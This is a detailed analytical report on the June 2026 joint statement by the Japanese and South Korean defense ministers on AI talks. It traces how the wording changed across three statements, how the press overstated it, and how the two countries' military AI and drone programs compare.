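# The June 2026 agreement between the defense ministers of Japan and South Korea to cooperate on AI

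## Background to the Seoul meeting of June 2026

On June 28, 2026, Japanese defense minister Shinjiro Koizumi and South Korean defense minister Ahn Gyu-back met in Seoul and issued a joint press statement, in which they agreed to continue exchanging views on artificial intelligence (AI) and other fields of advanced science and technology. The Japanese text, *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026), has six short paragraphs, and only a small part of it concerns AI. The rest covers North Korea's nuclear weapons, rescue at sea, the two air forces' aerobatic teams, and regular meetings, which the two ministries had been trying to establish since September 2025.

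A joint press statement, which two governments publish together after a meeting, records political intentions and is not a treaty. Parliaments do not ratify it, courts cannot enforce it, and either government can let an item lapse without formally withdrawing. Officials may still treat it as their instructions. In January 2026 the same two ministers announced a naval rescue exercise and talks between their ministries on AI, and both had taken place by the end of June.

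### Two allies of the United States

Japan and South Korea are each allied with the United States under separate treaties, and American forces have bases in both countries. The United States has committed to help defend each of them, but Japan and South Korea are not allies and have not committed to defend each other. To do things that allies do routinely, such as refueling each other's aircraft or sharing classified data, they need either a special arrangement each time or a dedicated agreement. They have had one such agreement, on protecting military secrets, since 2016. Japan would like another, on supplies, but South Korea has not accepted it.

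Much of what the Japanese and South Korean militaries do together also involves the United States. Security cooperation among the three countries, usually called trilateral cooperation, includes joint exercises. The defense ministers' joint statements of September 2025, January 2026 and June 2026 all mention bilateral and trilateral cooperation together.

The reasons for the distance are historical. Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and the two countries normalized relations only in 1965. Colonial-era grievances and a dispute over islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims (Dokdo in Korean, Takeshima in Japanese) still interrupt defense contacts from time to time. Japan's armed forces are themselves a sensitive subject. They are called the Self-Defense Forces because Japan's postwar constitution renounces war, but many Koreans remain wary of them. Talks on the supply agreement failed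 in 2012 amid public anger in Korea at the idea that these forces might one day enter Korean territory, as Park recalled in *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (2026).

Relations have improved unevenly since then. According to AsiaOne's *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearisation goal, closer defence ties* (2026), the two governments have worked since 2022, with American encouragement, to get past their historical differences. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, have continued that policy, and in January 2026 they agreed to visit each other more often. The defense ministers' meetings are part of this effort, and their timing has tended to follow that of the leaders' summits.

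### What military AI covers

Armed forces use AI in systems ranging from office software to weapons. In analysis, a program can search thousands of satellite photographs and mark the few in which a missile launcher seems to have moved, so that a human analyst looks at those first. In command support, software combines reports from radars, ships and aircraft into a single picture and suggests to officers which unit should respond. AI also allows unmanned vehicles to do more without a remote pilot. An underwater drone, for example, can search a harbor and pick out objects that look like mines.

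An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Not every unmanned system is an autonomous weapon. The drone in the harbor carries no weapon, and many armed drones fire only when a person gives the command.

The ministers have never defined AI in their joint statements. In September 2025 and January 2026 they only listed it beside unmanned systems and space as an example of advanced technology. The statements leave room for years of useful talks on AI that touch nothing either ministry would regard as secret, such as translation or aircraft maintenance, but also for talks on missile defense.

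### The meetings from September 2025 onward

The series began on September 8, 2025, before Koizumi took office, when Gen Nakatani, then Japan's defense minister, met Ahn in Seoul during the Seoul Defense Dialogue, an annual security conference. Their joint statement, *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025), describes this as the first visit to South Korea by a Japanese defense minister in ten years. At the meeting, which followed an August 23 summit between Lee and Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, Nakatani and Ahn agreed to more mutual visits and more regular consultation. They also agreed to look for possible cooperation on AI.

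Koizumi and Ahn first met on November 1, 2025 in Malaysia, where both were attending a conference of Southeast Asian defense ministers and their partners. According to *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, the ministers expressed serious concern about North Korea's nuclear and missile programs and its growing military cooperation with Russia. (ROK, for Republic of Korea, is South Korea's official abbreviation.) *S. Korea–Japan Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, does not mention Russia and puts more weight on the future of relations between the two countries. The difference probably means little, since both releases are short and Ahn had agreed to a joint statement that mentioned Russia less than two months earlier.

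The meeting of January 30, 2026 in Yokosuka, a naval port south of Tokyo and Koizumi's hometown, produced more. Ahn traveled there shortly after Lee and Takaichi had met in Nara, Takaichi's home prefecture. Koizumi described the results in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, January 30, 2026* (2026). The ministers would visit each other and hold a formal meeting every year. Their navies would hold a humanitarian search and rescue exercise, the first in almost a decade. Officials of the two ministries would begin discussing possible cooperation in AI, unmanned systems and space. The ministers also agreed to more exchanges between military units and between people, and welcomed a recent exchange between Japanese and South Korean officer candidates. Afterwards the two men played table tennis, Ahn's hobby, and Koizumi has used the rally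 as a metaphor for the relationship ever since.

The ministers spoke again by video on April 8, for 35 minutes. They mostly discussed events outside their two countries. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Video Conference* (2026), they talked about the situation around Iran and North Korea's missile launches, and Koizumi thanked the South Korean air force for helping to transport Japanese nationals.

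The most important contact below ministerial level that spring was a security dialogue in Seoul on May 7. The forum brings together the two countries' foreign and defense ministries. The May round was its fourteenth and the first at vice-ministerial level, a change that followed from the leaders' January summit. The participants discussed North Korea, the wider Indo-Pacific and the Middle East, explained their defense policies to each other, and agreed to keep meeting regularly at the new level. They also wanted closer trilateral contact among diplomats and defense officials so that joint exercises would continue. AI does not appear in the Japanese account of the meeting.

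*第１４回日韓安全保障対話の開催（結果）* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists all the earlier rounds of the Japan–South Korea security dialogue, which helps in judging how reliable a promise of regular talks is. The dialogue started in June 1998 and at first met roughly every year or two. Both governments had treated it as a standing forum, but it twice went more than five years without meeting, from December 2009 to April 2015 and from March 2018 to April 2023.

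Koizumi and Ahn met next on May 30 in Singapore, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly conference of Asian defense officials. They set the rescue exercise for June and agreed to arrange for Koizumi to visit Seoul soon, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *日韓防衛相会談について* (2026). Koizumi visited four weeks later.

Both governments count the Seoul meeting of June 28 as the sixth between Koizumi and Ahn. The contacts described here total five, including the April video call, so the official figure either includes another conversation or counts Ahn's September 2025 meeting with Nakatani. The pace was unusual. In Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Sunday, June 28, 2026* (2026), Koizumi said that the two countries' defense ministers had visited each other within a single year only twice before, and not for 23 years.

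Contacts cooled over the summer. In August Koizumi visited a controversial war shrine in Tokyo, which drew criticism from Seoul, and in early September Japan sent a vice minister to the Seoul Defense Dialogue in his place. The ministers still held another video call on September 15, in which Ahn spoke of the trust built up during his time in office and both men reaffirmed the importance of bilateral and trilateral cooperation (The Korea Herald, *Defense chiefs of S. Korea, Japan agree on defense cooperation*, 2026). One week later President Lee approved Kang Shin-chul's appointment as defense minister to succeed Ahn (The Korea Times, *Lee approves appointments of finance, defense, land minister nominees*, 2026). The change matters for what became of Koizumi and Ahn's plans because so much of the progress up to June had rested on their rapport.

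### The two days in Seoul

Koizumi arrived on Saturday, June 27, for his first visit to South Korea as defense minister. He first laid flowers at the Seoul National Cemetery, where veterans of the Korean War are buried. Ahn then took him in a ministry helicopter to Wonju Air Base, home of the Black Eagles, the South Korean air force's aerobatic team, and Koizumi sat in the cockpit of one of their aircraft. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Defense Minister Koizumi's Visit to the Republic of Korea (Overview)* (2026) describes this as the first visit to the base by a foreign defense minister. Visiting the team was a way to mark the end of a quarrel over its refueling in Japan. Japan had turned down a refueling request in November because of a flight near the disputed islets, but in January the team refueled at a Japanese air base in Okinawa on its way to Saudi Arabia.

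The formal talks took place on Sunday morning at South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, after an honor guard review. Chinese and Russian bombers had made a joint flight near Japan the day before, and Koizumi said after the talks that he and Ahn had been able to compare information on it. Later that day, at the Defense Media Agency, which handles the South Korean military's publicity, Ahn gave Koizumi framed newspaper articles about visits to Korea by Koizumi's father, former prime minister Junichiro Koizumi. The two ministers then took questions and heard opinions from Korean students and young professionals and from Japanese students living in Korea. Afterwards they played a table tennis doubles match on the same side. Koizumi also called on the South Korean foreign minister, Cho Hyun, that day.

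The Japanese ministry's list of main events includes no briefing or demonstration on AI. As far as the public record shows, AI came up in the Sunday morning talks and the statement that followed, and the rest of the program served mainly to show the public in both countries that their defense ministers got on well.

### Two errors in the press coverage

Some reports of the June visit contain mistakes that bear on how new the agreement was. Nakatani had visited South Korea in September 2025, less than ten months earlier, but Park, writing in The Korea Times on the day of the June visit, called it the first by a Japanese defense minister for bilateral talks in 11 years. The mistake may have arisen because Nakatani's trip coincided with the Seoul Defense Dialogue and could be taken for conference attendance with a meeting on the side. Both governments treated it as a bilateral visit. Nakatani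 and Ahn welcomed it in a joint statement as the first in ten years, and in the Yokosuka statement of January 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *日韓防衛相共同プレスステートメント*, 2026), Koizumi and Ahn described Ahn's own trip as the return visit.

The other error is AsiaOne's report that the ministers agreed on June 28 to revive joint search and rescue drills. They had agreed to do that in January, and the two navies held the exercise on June 7, west of Japan's Goto Islands, as Naval News reported in *Japan And South Korea Resume SAREX After Nine-Year Hiatus* (2026). In Seoul, the ministers agreed to develop the exercise further, so that it would prepare the two navies for a wider range of accidents at sea.

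## What the joint statement says about AI

AI comes up twice in the June statement, both times in reference to talks. In the Japanese text from Japan's Ministry of Defense, the ministers first praised several things the two sides had done since January, including discussions on AI between the defense authorities. Two paragraphs later, they agreed to continue exchanging views on AI and other fields of advanced science and technology cooperation. How much this added depends on what the ministries had already agreed and, to some extent, on which language version one reads.

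### Three statements in ten months

In their September 2025 joint statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, Nakatani and Ahn agreed to explore possible cooperation on AI. Koizumi and Ahn assigned that work to officials in January 2026, according to the ministry's text. The officials had talked at least once by June.

| Joint statement | Fields the ministers named | What they undertook to do | AI talks they reported |
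|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025, Seoul | AI, unmanned systems, space | Explore the possibility of cooperation | None |
| January 30, 2026, Yokosuka | AI, unmanned systems, space | Have the defense authorities hold discussions to explore cooperation | None |
| June 28, 2026, Seoul | AI and "other" advanced science and technology | Continue exchanging views | Discussions between the defense authorities |

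In September, the ministers wanted to find out whether they could cooperate on AI. In January, they instructed officials to discuss this, and the officials did so within five months. This is some progress for two ministries whose main security dialogue has twice lapsed for more than five years. But in June the ministers reported only that discussions had taken place and that more would follow. They did not say whether cooperation was possible or identify a problem the two sides could work on together.

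The June statement also no longer lists unmanned systems and space, which presumably fall under the "other" fields. In January the ministers had announced discussions on AI, unmanned systems and space, but in June they praised only those on AI. The phrasing suggests that the talks up to June had dealt with AI alone, though officials may have discussed the other two fields and the ministers preferred not to mention it.

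The Japanese noun for the talks also changed. In January, officials were to hold *giron* (discussions) with the stated aim of exploring cooperation. In June, the ministers used *giron* for past talks and *iken kōkan* (an exchange of views) for future ones. Japan's Ministry of Defense had used *iken kōkan* in April for the ministers' conversation about Iran and North Korea, and the term does not imply that the talks will produce a result. The change deserves little weight, however, because the same June sentence treats AI as a field of "cooperation".

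Koizumi kept Nakatani's language on AI almost unchanged when he succeeded him as minister. This is modest evidence that the ministries themselves, not just the two ministers, want the talks. That evidence became more relevant when Ahn was leaving office in September 2026.

### The Korean wording

The South Korean ministry released its own version of the June statement. Yonhap, South Korea's largest news agency, quoted the passage on AI in *한일 국방장관 회담* (2026), which the news site Pressian carried. In the Korean version, the ministers agreed to pursue discussions between the two countries on areas of cooperation in advanced science and technology, such as AI.

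The Korean noun is *nonui*, discussions, written with the same two Chinese characters as the Japanese *giron*, in reverse order. In June, Seoul therefore kept the kind of word both sides had used for the earlier talks, while Tokyo switched to the looser one. In the Japanese text, the ministers "continue" an exchange, which implies that one is already under way. The Korean verb, *chujin*, means to pursue or push forward, and can apply to a new undertaking as well as an existing one. The Korean text uses a word for continuing in the same sentence, but for the exchanges between the aerobatic teams.

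The Korean version is arguably slightly more energetic and the Japanese slightly more exact about the history. These small differences could come from two drafting teams that agreed on the substance. The Japanese text has no clause of the kind often found in treaties to say which language prevails, but with so little at stake, nobody is likely to need one.

In both languages, the sentence lists three things the ministers agreed to do: develop cooperation and exchanges between the aerobatic teams, develop the rescue exercise further, and talk about advanced technology. The first two build on existing activities, but on AI the ministers agreed only to talk. Even the firmer items had limits. South Korea's defense ministry told Yonhap that it had not decided to make the Black Eagles' refueling stops in Japan a regular arrangement.

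### From the text to the headlines

Several English versions of the AI clause appeared on the same day. The closest to the Korean is in *South Korea, Japan agree to deepen defense ties, expand aerobatic team exchanges* (Yu, 2026), an AI-assisted translation in which the ministers agree "to pursue bilateral discussions on cooperation" in advanced fields including AI. Park quoted the statement as "continuing discussions on cooperating in cutting-edge technology sectors", which is also faithful and matches the Japanese verb.

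Park goes much further in the opening sentence, writing that the two countries "will cooperate in developing" AI and other technologies for the defense sector. Neither original supports this, and the ministers did not agree to build any AI system. English uses "develop" both for letting a relationship grow and for building a technology, but Japanese and Korean have separate words for these. The Japanese text and the Korean passage use only the word for letting a relationship grow, which the ministers applied to aerobatic teams, rescue exercises and defense relations in general.

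A different error appears in Bernama's *S. Korea, Japan Agree To Continue Defence Exchanges, Cooperation, Including In AI* (2026). Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, was carrying a report from Yonhap's English service, which put "push for greater cooperation" in quotation marks as if the ministers had written it. *Chujin* can mean "push for", but its object in the Korean is discussions. The translation probably left that word out, which makes the ministers seem to be pushing for cooperation itself. "Greater" has no counterpart in the Korean that Yonhap's domestic service quoted. Jeon (2026), in *South Korea, Japan defense chiefs reaffirm Korean Peninsula denuclearization at Seoul talks*, also turned discussions into cooperation, though more mildly, by reporting an agreement to "pursue cooperation".

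Translation cannot fully explain the stronger wording, because Korean outlets also strengthened the clause in Korean. Seoul Shinmun announced stronger AI cooperation in its headline, *한일 국방협력 확대…특수비행팀 교류·AI 협력 강화* (2026). Lee (2026), who reports for the South Korean government's own news portal, did the same in *한일 국방장관 회담… AI·특수비행팀 협력 및 한일 안보 협력 강화*. Most of the change probably comes from shortening the statement. Yonhap's first sentence applied the single verb "strengthen" to the aerobatic teams, the rescue exercise and advanced technology, so a headline writer who picks out AI ends up with a promise that the ministers had not made. The ministers did use "strengthen" near the end of the statement, but about communication and effort in defense relations as a whole.

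*Güney Kore ve Japonya, savunmanın yanı sıra yapay zeka ve ileri teknolojide* (2026), from the Turkish outlet Haberler, described a decision to expand defense cooperation to cover AI. "Expand" makes AI sound like a new subject, but the subject was almost ten months old by then.

News reports had overstated the results of the earlier meetings too. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported an agreement to strengthen cooperation in advanced technology, but the ministers had only agreed to explore whether cooperation was possible. In January the South China Morning Post reported, in the subheading of *Japan and South Korea upgrade defence pact*, that the two defense chiefs had agreed to "joint AI, space, and drone development". The January text contained no such agreement, and there was no pact to upgrade. A reader who followed only the headlines would believe that Japan and South Korea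 had agreed to cooperate on military AI three times in ten months. The texts show that the ministers decided each time only to explore cooperation or to continue exploring it.

Some accounts understated the role of AI. Jiji Press' *Japan, S. Korea Defense Chiefs Agree to Enhance Exchanges* (2026) covered the aerobatic teams but not AI. Two days before the meeting, in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, June 26, 2026* (2026), Koizumi listed the purposes of the trip without mentioning AI. In the article for the government portal, Lee wrote that AI cooperation would increase but left the AI discussions, the only AI activity that had already taken place, out of the list of what the ministers had praised.

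These omissions suggest that AI was a secondary item for the people closest to the meeting, at least on the Japanese side. Bernama's report interpreted the emphasis on aerobatics and rescue at sea as a sign that the two governments wanted more contact in non-combat fields, because many South Koreans are uneasy about direct military exchanges with Japan. Unspecified talks on AI may have been included for the same reason, since they sound forward-looking and do not bring Japanese troops near Korea.

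### Koizumi's remark on defense equipment

The summary Koizumi gave reporters on the afternoon of June 28 closely follows the joint statement, but adds an item between the rescue exercise and AI that the statement does not contain. According to the English transcript from Japan's Ministry of Defense, he said the ministers had also "concurred" to hold discussions on defense equipment and technology cooperation, taking into account Japan's new rules on arms exports.

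The addition matters because it is more concrete than anything in the AI clause. Officials can exchange views on AI without handing anything over, but talks on equipment and technology concern things that one country might supply to the other or that the two might make together. Some of those things, such as drones and sensors, increasingly contain AI.

The discrepancy has at least three possible explanations. The ministers may have agreed on equipment talks but chosen to keep them out of a text that the Korean public would read, which would be consistent with the sensitivity over military exchanges. Or Koizumi may have raised the subject, met no objection, and counted this as agreement. Japan certainly wanted more than the statement included. Yonhap reported that the supply agreement Tokyo wants was not on the formal agenda but that the Japanese side might have brought it up anyway. According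 to News On Japan's *Japan and South Korea Agree to Strengthen AI and Training*, a defense ministry official would not comment on whether the ministers had discussed it. Finally, Koizumi may have been spelling out what Tokyo understands by "other" fields of technology cooperation, but he mentioned equipment and advanced technology separately, which counts against this explanation.

The Korean coverage does not settle whether Seoul saw equipment talks as agreed. Yonhap's report and Park's article do not mention them, but both went online before Koizumi spoke at 5:18 p.m. Yu's article appeared almost two hours after he spoke and does not mention them either. That is a slight reason to doubt that Seoul saw them as agreed, though a reporter working from the South Korean ministry's material could easily have missed a Japanese press conference. The transcript is also a provisional translation by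 an outside company, so the word "concurred" should not be given much weight. The evidence establishes only that Japan's minister publicly said there would be such talks, and that the two ministers did not put this in their joint text.

### What the text leaves out

The June statement does not name an AI project or set a budget for one. It sets no date for the next exchange of views and makes no working group or office responsible for AI cooperation. The ministers did not specify the rank of the officials who would meet or ask them to report back. They also did not address whether the officials may share classified material or how either country's forces should use AI, including whether a person must approve an attack. Like any joint press statement, the June statement is not binding.

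The ministers could be more definite when they wanted to be. Their January promise of yearly meetings, for example, gives outsiders something to check.

The AI clause may still have a practical effect. The January text also gave no date or level for the AI discussions, and they took place. The rescue exercise, too, began as an undated line in that text. So far, officials have mostly done what the ministers' vague sentences described. But the June sentence describes so little that the ministries could fully satisfy it by meeting once a year to compare notes.

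### The discussions that had already taken place

The most substantial claim about AI in the June statement is that the two countries' defense authorities have already held discussions on it. If they did so between January 30 and June 28, then a channel for such discussions exists. Neither ministry appears to have published when the discussions took place, what they covered, or how senior the participants were. It is also unclear whether the officials met more than once, or in person.

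The official accounts of other contacts that spring give no details about cooperation on AI. The Japanese summary of the ministers' video call in April does not mention it. According to the summary from Japan's Ministry of Defense, the ministers on May 30 welcomed "active" exchanges between the defense authorities since January. These might include talks on AI, but the summary gives no examples. The vice-ministerial dialogue of May 7 was an obvious occasion to discuss AI because senior defense officials from both countries attended. However, neither the Japanese account nor The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Hold First Vice Ministerial Security Talks* (2026), which relied on the South Korean foreign ministry, mentions AI.

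The lack of an announcement is hard to interpret. Defense officials hold many working meetings without announcing them, and an early conversation about AI might have produced nothing to announce. But Japan's ministry published a summary of a 35-minute video call, so it doesn't publicize only major events. The talks may have been too junior to merit a notice, or one side may have preferred to keep them quiet. Senior defense officials met in Tokyo in October and, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm cooperation* (2026), reaffirmed their cooperation against North Korean threats, but no public notice of a further round of talks on AI has surfaced.

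A well-documented meeting on AI from this period is easy to mistake for the one the defense ministers praised. On February 5, 2026, six days after Koizumi and Ahn met in Yokosuka, the two countries' foreign ministries held their first working-level meeting on AI, in Tokyo. The South Korean foreign ministry's *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries’ AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026) names the two division directors who led it and gives their posts. The two sides compared national AI policies and discussed global rules for AI in bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, and in the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. They also looked for practical ways to cooperate on "physical AI", meaning AI that operates robots and other machines, and agreed to meet regularly.

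The release does not mention either defense ministry, and it traces the February meeting to a joint committee on science and technology that had met in November 2025. The June statement refers to discussions between *defense* authorities, so the release cannot substitute for the missing record of those discussions. It does show that a public record of such talks can include a date, a place, two names and a list of subjects. Neither government has publicly connected the civilian and military talks, but they would be most likely to overlap on physical AI, because the software that steers a warehouse robot has a good deal in common with the software that steers an unmanned vehicle.

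## The case for cooperating: shared threats and two military AI programs

Koizumi and Ahn have publicly argued for defense cooperation in general but have said little about why it should include AI. In January, Koizumi told reporters that Japan and South Korea were close neighbors in the same "severe security environment", and that talks on AI, unmanned systems and space would serve a "future-oriented and mutually beneficial" relationship, according to the transcript from Japan's Ministry of Defense. The reason for including AI is easy to infer. The two countries watch the same missiles, ships and aircraft, and both are running short of soldiers and have turned to AI and drones to compensate. Each should therefore have data and experience that the other could use. The shared threats and shortages are easy to document, but whether the two ministries have much to offer each other depends on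 what they are building.

### The threats both militaries watch

North Korea is the clearest threat that Japan and South Korea share. Its missiles can reach both countries and the American bases in each, and a war in Korea would probably involve Japan because American forces based in Japan would help defend the South. By combining their measurements, the two militaries can also cover more of a missile's flight than either can alone. North Korea fires many of its test missiles east, toward Japan. South Korean radars are close to the launch sites and can follow the climb, while the curve of the earth hides the start of the flight from radars in Japan. Japanese radars and ships are better placed to track the descent.

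Both air forces also monitor joint flights by Chinese and Russian bombers, like the one on June 27. Koizumi called that flight a demonstration of force against Japan, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. But earlier flights, which began in 2019, have also passed through South Korea's air defense identification zone, the area in which it asks foreign aircraft to identify themselves. When they do, both countries send up fighters, and their pilots may photograph the same bombers within hours of each other.

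Japan's and South Korea's security concerns overlap less on China alone. In its budget request for 2027, Japan's Ministry of Defense counted five deployments of Chinese aircraft carriers to the Pacific in 2025, up from two in 2022. Takeoffs and landings by carrier aircraft there rose from about 320 to about 1,460. The Japanese government calls China's military activities the greatest strategic challenge the country has ever faced, according to News On Japan's *Japan Defense White Paper Highlights AI and Drone Warfare* (2026). South Korea is also concerned about China and Russia, according to Arthur's *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (2026), but its defense ministry is mainly paying for ways to detect and respond to North Korean nuclear and missile threats. Chinese carriers in the western Pacific are mostly Japan's problem, which matters for AI because pooling data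 only helps if both countries want to recognize the same things.

The governments' case also rests on American encouragement. But in August 2026, two months after the June meeting, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would scale back planned exercises with South Korea, calling them "totally inappropriate and hostile" and pointing to good relations with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. If American support is less certain, Japan and South Korea, which both rely on it, have more reason to deal with each other directly.

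Japan and South Korea also have more reason to rely on themselves, and South Korea has so far spent its money on doing so. An American general would command the combined South Korean and American forces in a war today, and Seoul wants to take over that role by 2029. Spending on the handover and on self-reliant defense will rise 32.1% in 2027 to 11.9 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). Little of that spending clearly requires cooperation with Japan.

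### Fewer recruits

South Korea had about 450,000 active troops in mid-2025, down from about 563,000 in 2019, according to figures its defense ministry gave a member of parliament. The country relies on conscription and has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, so the ministry has known for years roughly how many young men it will be able to call up. To help make up for the smaller force, the ministry is using more reservists, and the 2027 budget provides for 7,000 full-time reserve posts, up from 3,700. It is also hiring private companies for some noncombat work.

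Japan has no conscription and must compete with employers for a shrinking number of young people. The Self-Defense Forces have 247,154 authorized posts, and about a tenth of them were empty in spring 2025. The defense ministry has requested money for 2027 to improve pay and food and provide private rooms in barracks. In the request's chapter on AI, the ministry gives two reasons to automate: the worsening shortage of personnel and the need for faster decisions.

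Ahn made the same connection in the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), arguing that falling troop numbers mean reorganizing units, personnel and equipment together, and that AI is "no longer optional" in doing so.

It is less clear how many personnel AI can replace. A camera that watches a stretch of border can replace some sentries, but somebody still has to check its alarms, repair it and respond to what it finds. Drones need operators and mechanics. Japan's ministry plans to hire outside companies to train people for both jobs on its new long-endurance drones, and South Korea's intends to train half a million "drone warriors". A soldier who can fly a drone may do the work of several who cannot, so these plans may still reduce the number of troops needed, but neither ministry can yet know by how much.

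This seems to be one of the better subjects for the talks. Each ministry will soon find out how many people an unmanned unit needs, which jobs disappeared and which new ones replaced them. Each could use the other's answers, and officials could discuss most of them without revealing what any sensor can detect.

### South Korea's AI transformation

South Korea's defense ministry calls its program "AX", for AI transformation. In 2025 it put its AI work under a single office, the Office of Advanced Power Planning, and opened the job of leading it to private-sector experts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced* (2025). A task force had begun reviewing AI issues that July. In November, Ahn chaired a meeting where the deputy chiefs of the armed services and a member of the presidential council on AI strategy reviewed the projects for 2026.

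The early projects are mostly administrative. They include an "AX hub", training for specialists, and AX-Sprint, which is meant to turn AI applications into usable products quickly. Later the ministry wants two software systems, an "AI policy staff" to support the minister's decisions and an "AI combat staff" to assist commanders on the battlefield. The combat system is more demanding, because a commander under attack may have a minute to decide whether to trust its advice, while an official can catch a mistake in a drafted memo the next morning.

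The ministry is also working on manned-unmanned teaming, in which the crew of an aircraft or vehicle directs unmanned machines alongside it. A tank crew could send a drone over the next hill. The drone would steer itself and pick out anything that looks like a vehicle, and the crew would decide what to do. In August 2025 officials heard reports on a plan to demonstrate such a system. The plan was still under discussion in November, so teaming is at the trial stage at most.

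South Korea's effort to open defense data to companies could matter more than any single system. A private AI company can find millions of pictures of cars and dogs, but very few thermal images of a missile launcher under a net. The armed forces have such images and usually keep them secret. In August 2025, officials reported progress on giving companies better access, and in November they were still working on it. iNews24's *국방부·산업부, 국방 AI 전환·수출 확대 위해 '철통 협력'* (2026) describes further plans from a June 2026 meeting that Ahn chaired with the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan. Kim wanted the military to adopt civilian technology for unmanned vehicles, ships and robots, and wanted companies to be able to test their products on military sites in return. The defense ministry proposed common standards for drones with both civilian and military uses. It also announced plans for a defense foundation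 model, a large AI system that engineers train on broad data and can then adapt to many military tasks.

South Korea's parliament passed a defense budget of 72.6 trillion won (about $54.7 billion) for 2027, 7.3% more than in 2026. The ministry had asked for an increase of 8.2%. It wanted to spend almost 20% more on drones, for swarms, reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it), and to spend more on AI and unmanned ground monitoring. Lawmakers cut the request mainly because a stronger won had made foreign weapons cheaper, so the cut gives little reason to think they had turned against drones or AI.

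Civilian spending is larger. President Lee announced 21.3 trillion won for AI and chipmaking in 2027, nearly double the 2026 amount, and promised to use the technology to make the military a "smart, elite force", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). Most of the money will go to things like data centers and factories, but it helps explain why the defense ministry is trying so hard to bring companies in.

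### Japan's priority fields and coastal drones

Japan's defense ministry adopted its first basic policy on using AI in July 2024. It chose seven priority fields: detecting and identifying targets, collecting and analyzing information, command and control, logistics, unmanned systems, cybersecurity, and office work. The ministry arranged the AI chapter of its 2027 budget request under the same seven headings, so the request shows what it wants in each.

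To detect targets, the ministry wants to add AI to the optical and infrared cameras on ships. The program would search the video for other vessels and objects, which should improve the lookout and allow for smaller crews. For command, the ministry wants a system at the joint headquarters that combines data from many sources, shows the current situation and helps officers select targets. It intends to buy existing foreign technology to get this system soon, and to build up Japanese technology alongside it. An "AI orchestrator" would send each of the staff's tasks to a suitable AI model, depending on the task's difficulty and secrecy. For example, it could send a question about train timetables to an ordinary model, but would have to keep one about a submarine's position on a protected system.

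Other projects are smaller or further off. The ministry wants to use AI to forecast demand for supplies. It also wants to study a satellite that would combine data from other satellites in orbit and send the results directly to weapons and units. And it is developing a drone that would accompany Japan's next fighter and use deception and electronic jamming, making some decisions on its own.

Most of these are still requests without a price. The ministry normally gives a sum for each project, but the government is rewriting its three main security documents, which Brookings expects it to release in December 2026 (*Japan’s national security*, 2026). The ministry has listed projects that depend on the new documents by name only. *Japan lodges 2027 draft budget request* (Bell, 2026) counts almost 170 such entries across the request. The AI projects with a price total only about 13 billion yen,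 less than a twentieth of what the ministry wants to spend on 17 American MQ-9B surveillance drones. That total will grow as the government adds the missing prices.

Unmanned systems get far more money. In its 2026 budget, the government set aside about $640 million for a coastal defense system called SHIELD, according to The Strategist's *Japan is pushing hard on autonomous weapons* (2026). SHIELD is meant to counter an invasion fleet with layers of unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater craft, many of them cheap enough to lose. In its 2027 request, the ministry asks for the same kinds of equipment without using the name SHIELD. It describes unmanned systems "absorbing" an enemy's attacks at sea while long-range missiles strike the ships.

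In March 2026 the ministry signed a contract to buy one type of small attack drone in quantity. It also signed contracts for trials of other unmanned systems, including a small multipurpose boat, and began studying tactics for small drones launched from ships. Units may not yet be able to use the drones well, and not every drone is an AI system. An MQ-9B, for example, normally has a human crew on the ground, and the 17 aircraft account for about 80% of the roughly 360 billion yen that Bell counts for drones in the 2027 request.

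The request totals about 8.9 trillion yen ($55.6 billion). Officials expect a significant increase once the government adopts its new plans, according to ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026), and Japanese media have speculated about a figure of 10 trillion yen. The defense ministry was considering a target of about 52,000 unmanned systems over five years, according to a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo cited in Zhang's *Japan’s reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That target comes from a preliminary draft and may change.

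At current exchange rates, the two countries' defense budgets are almost the same size. Neither country would be a junior partner, which probably makes sharing easier politically, and neither is far enough ahead that it would give away much more than it received.

### Comparing the two programs

| Field | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and identifying targets | AI for ships' cameras: requested for 2027 | More money for AI and unmanned ground monitoring in 2027 |
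| Command | Decision support for the joint headquarters: requested for 2027 | "AI combat staff" for commanders: planned |
| General-purpose AI | "AI orchestrator" that selects among models: requested for 2027 | Defense foundation model: planned |
| Drones that work with crewed vehicles | Companion for the next fighter: in research and development | Manned-unmanned teaming: demonstration in preparation |
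| Small drones | One attack drone under contract for purchase in quantity; others in trials | Swarms, reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions: larger 2027 budget |
| Logistics and office work | Forecasts of demand for supplies: requested for 2027 | Administrative projects: first stage of the program |

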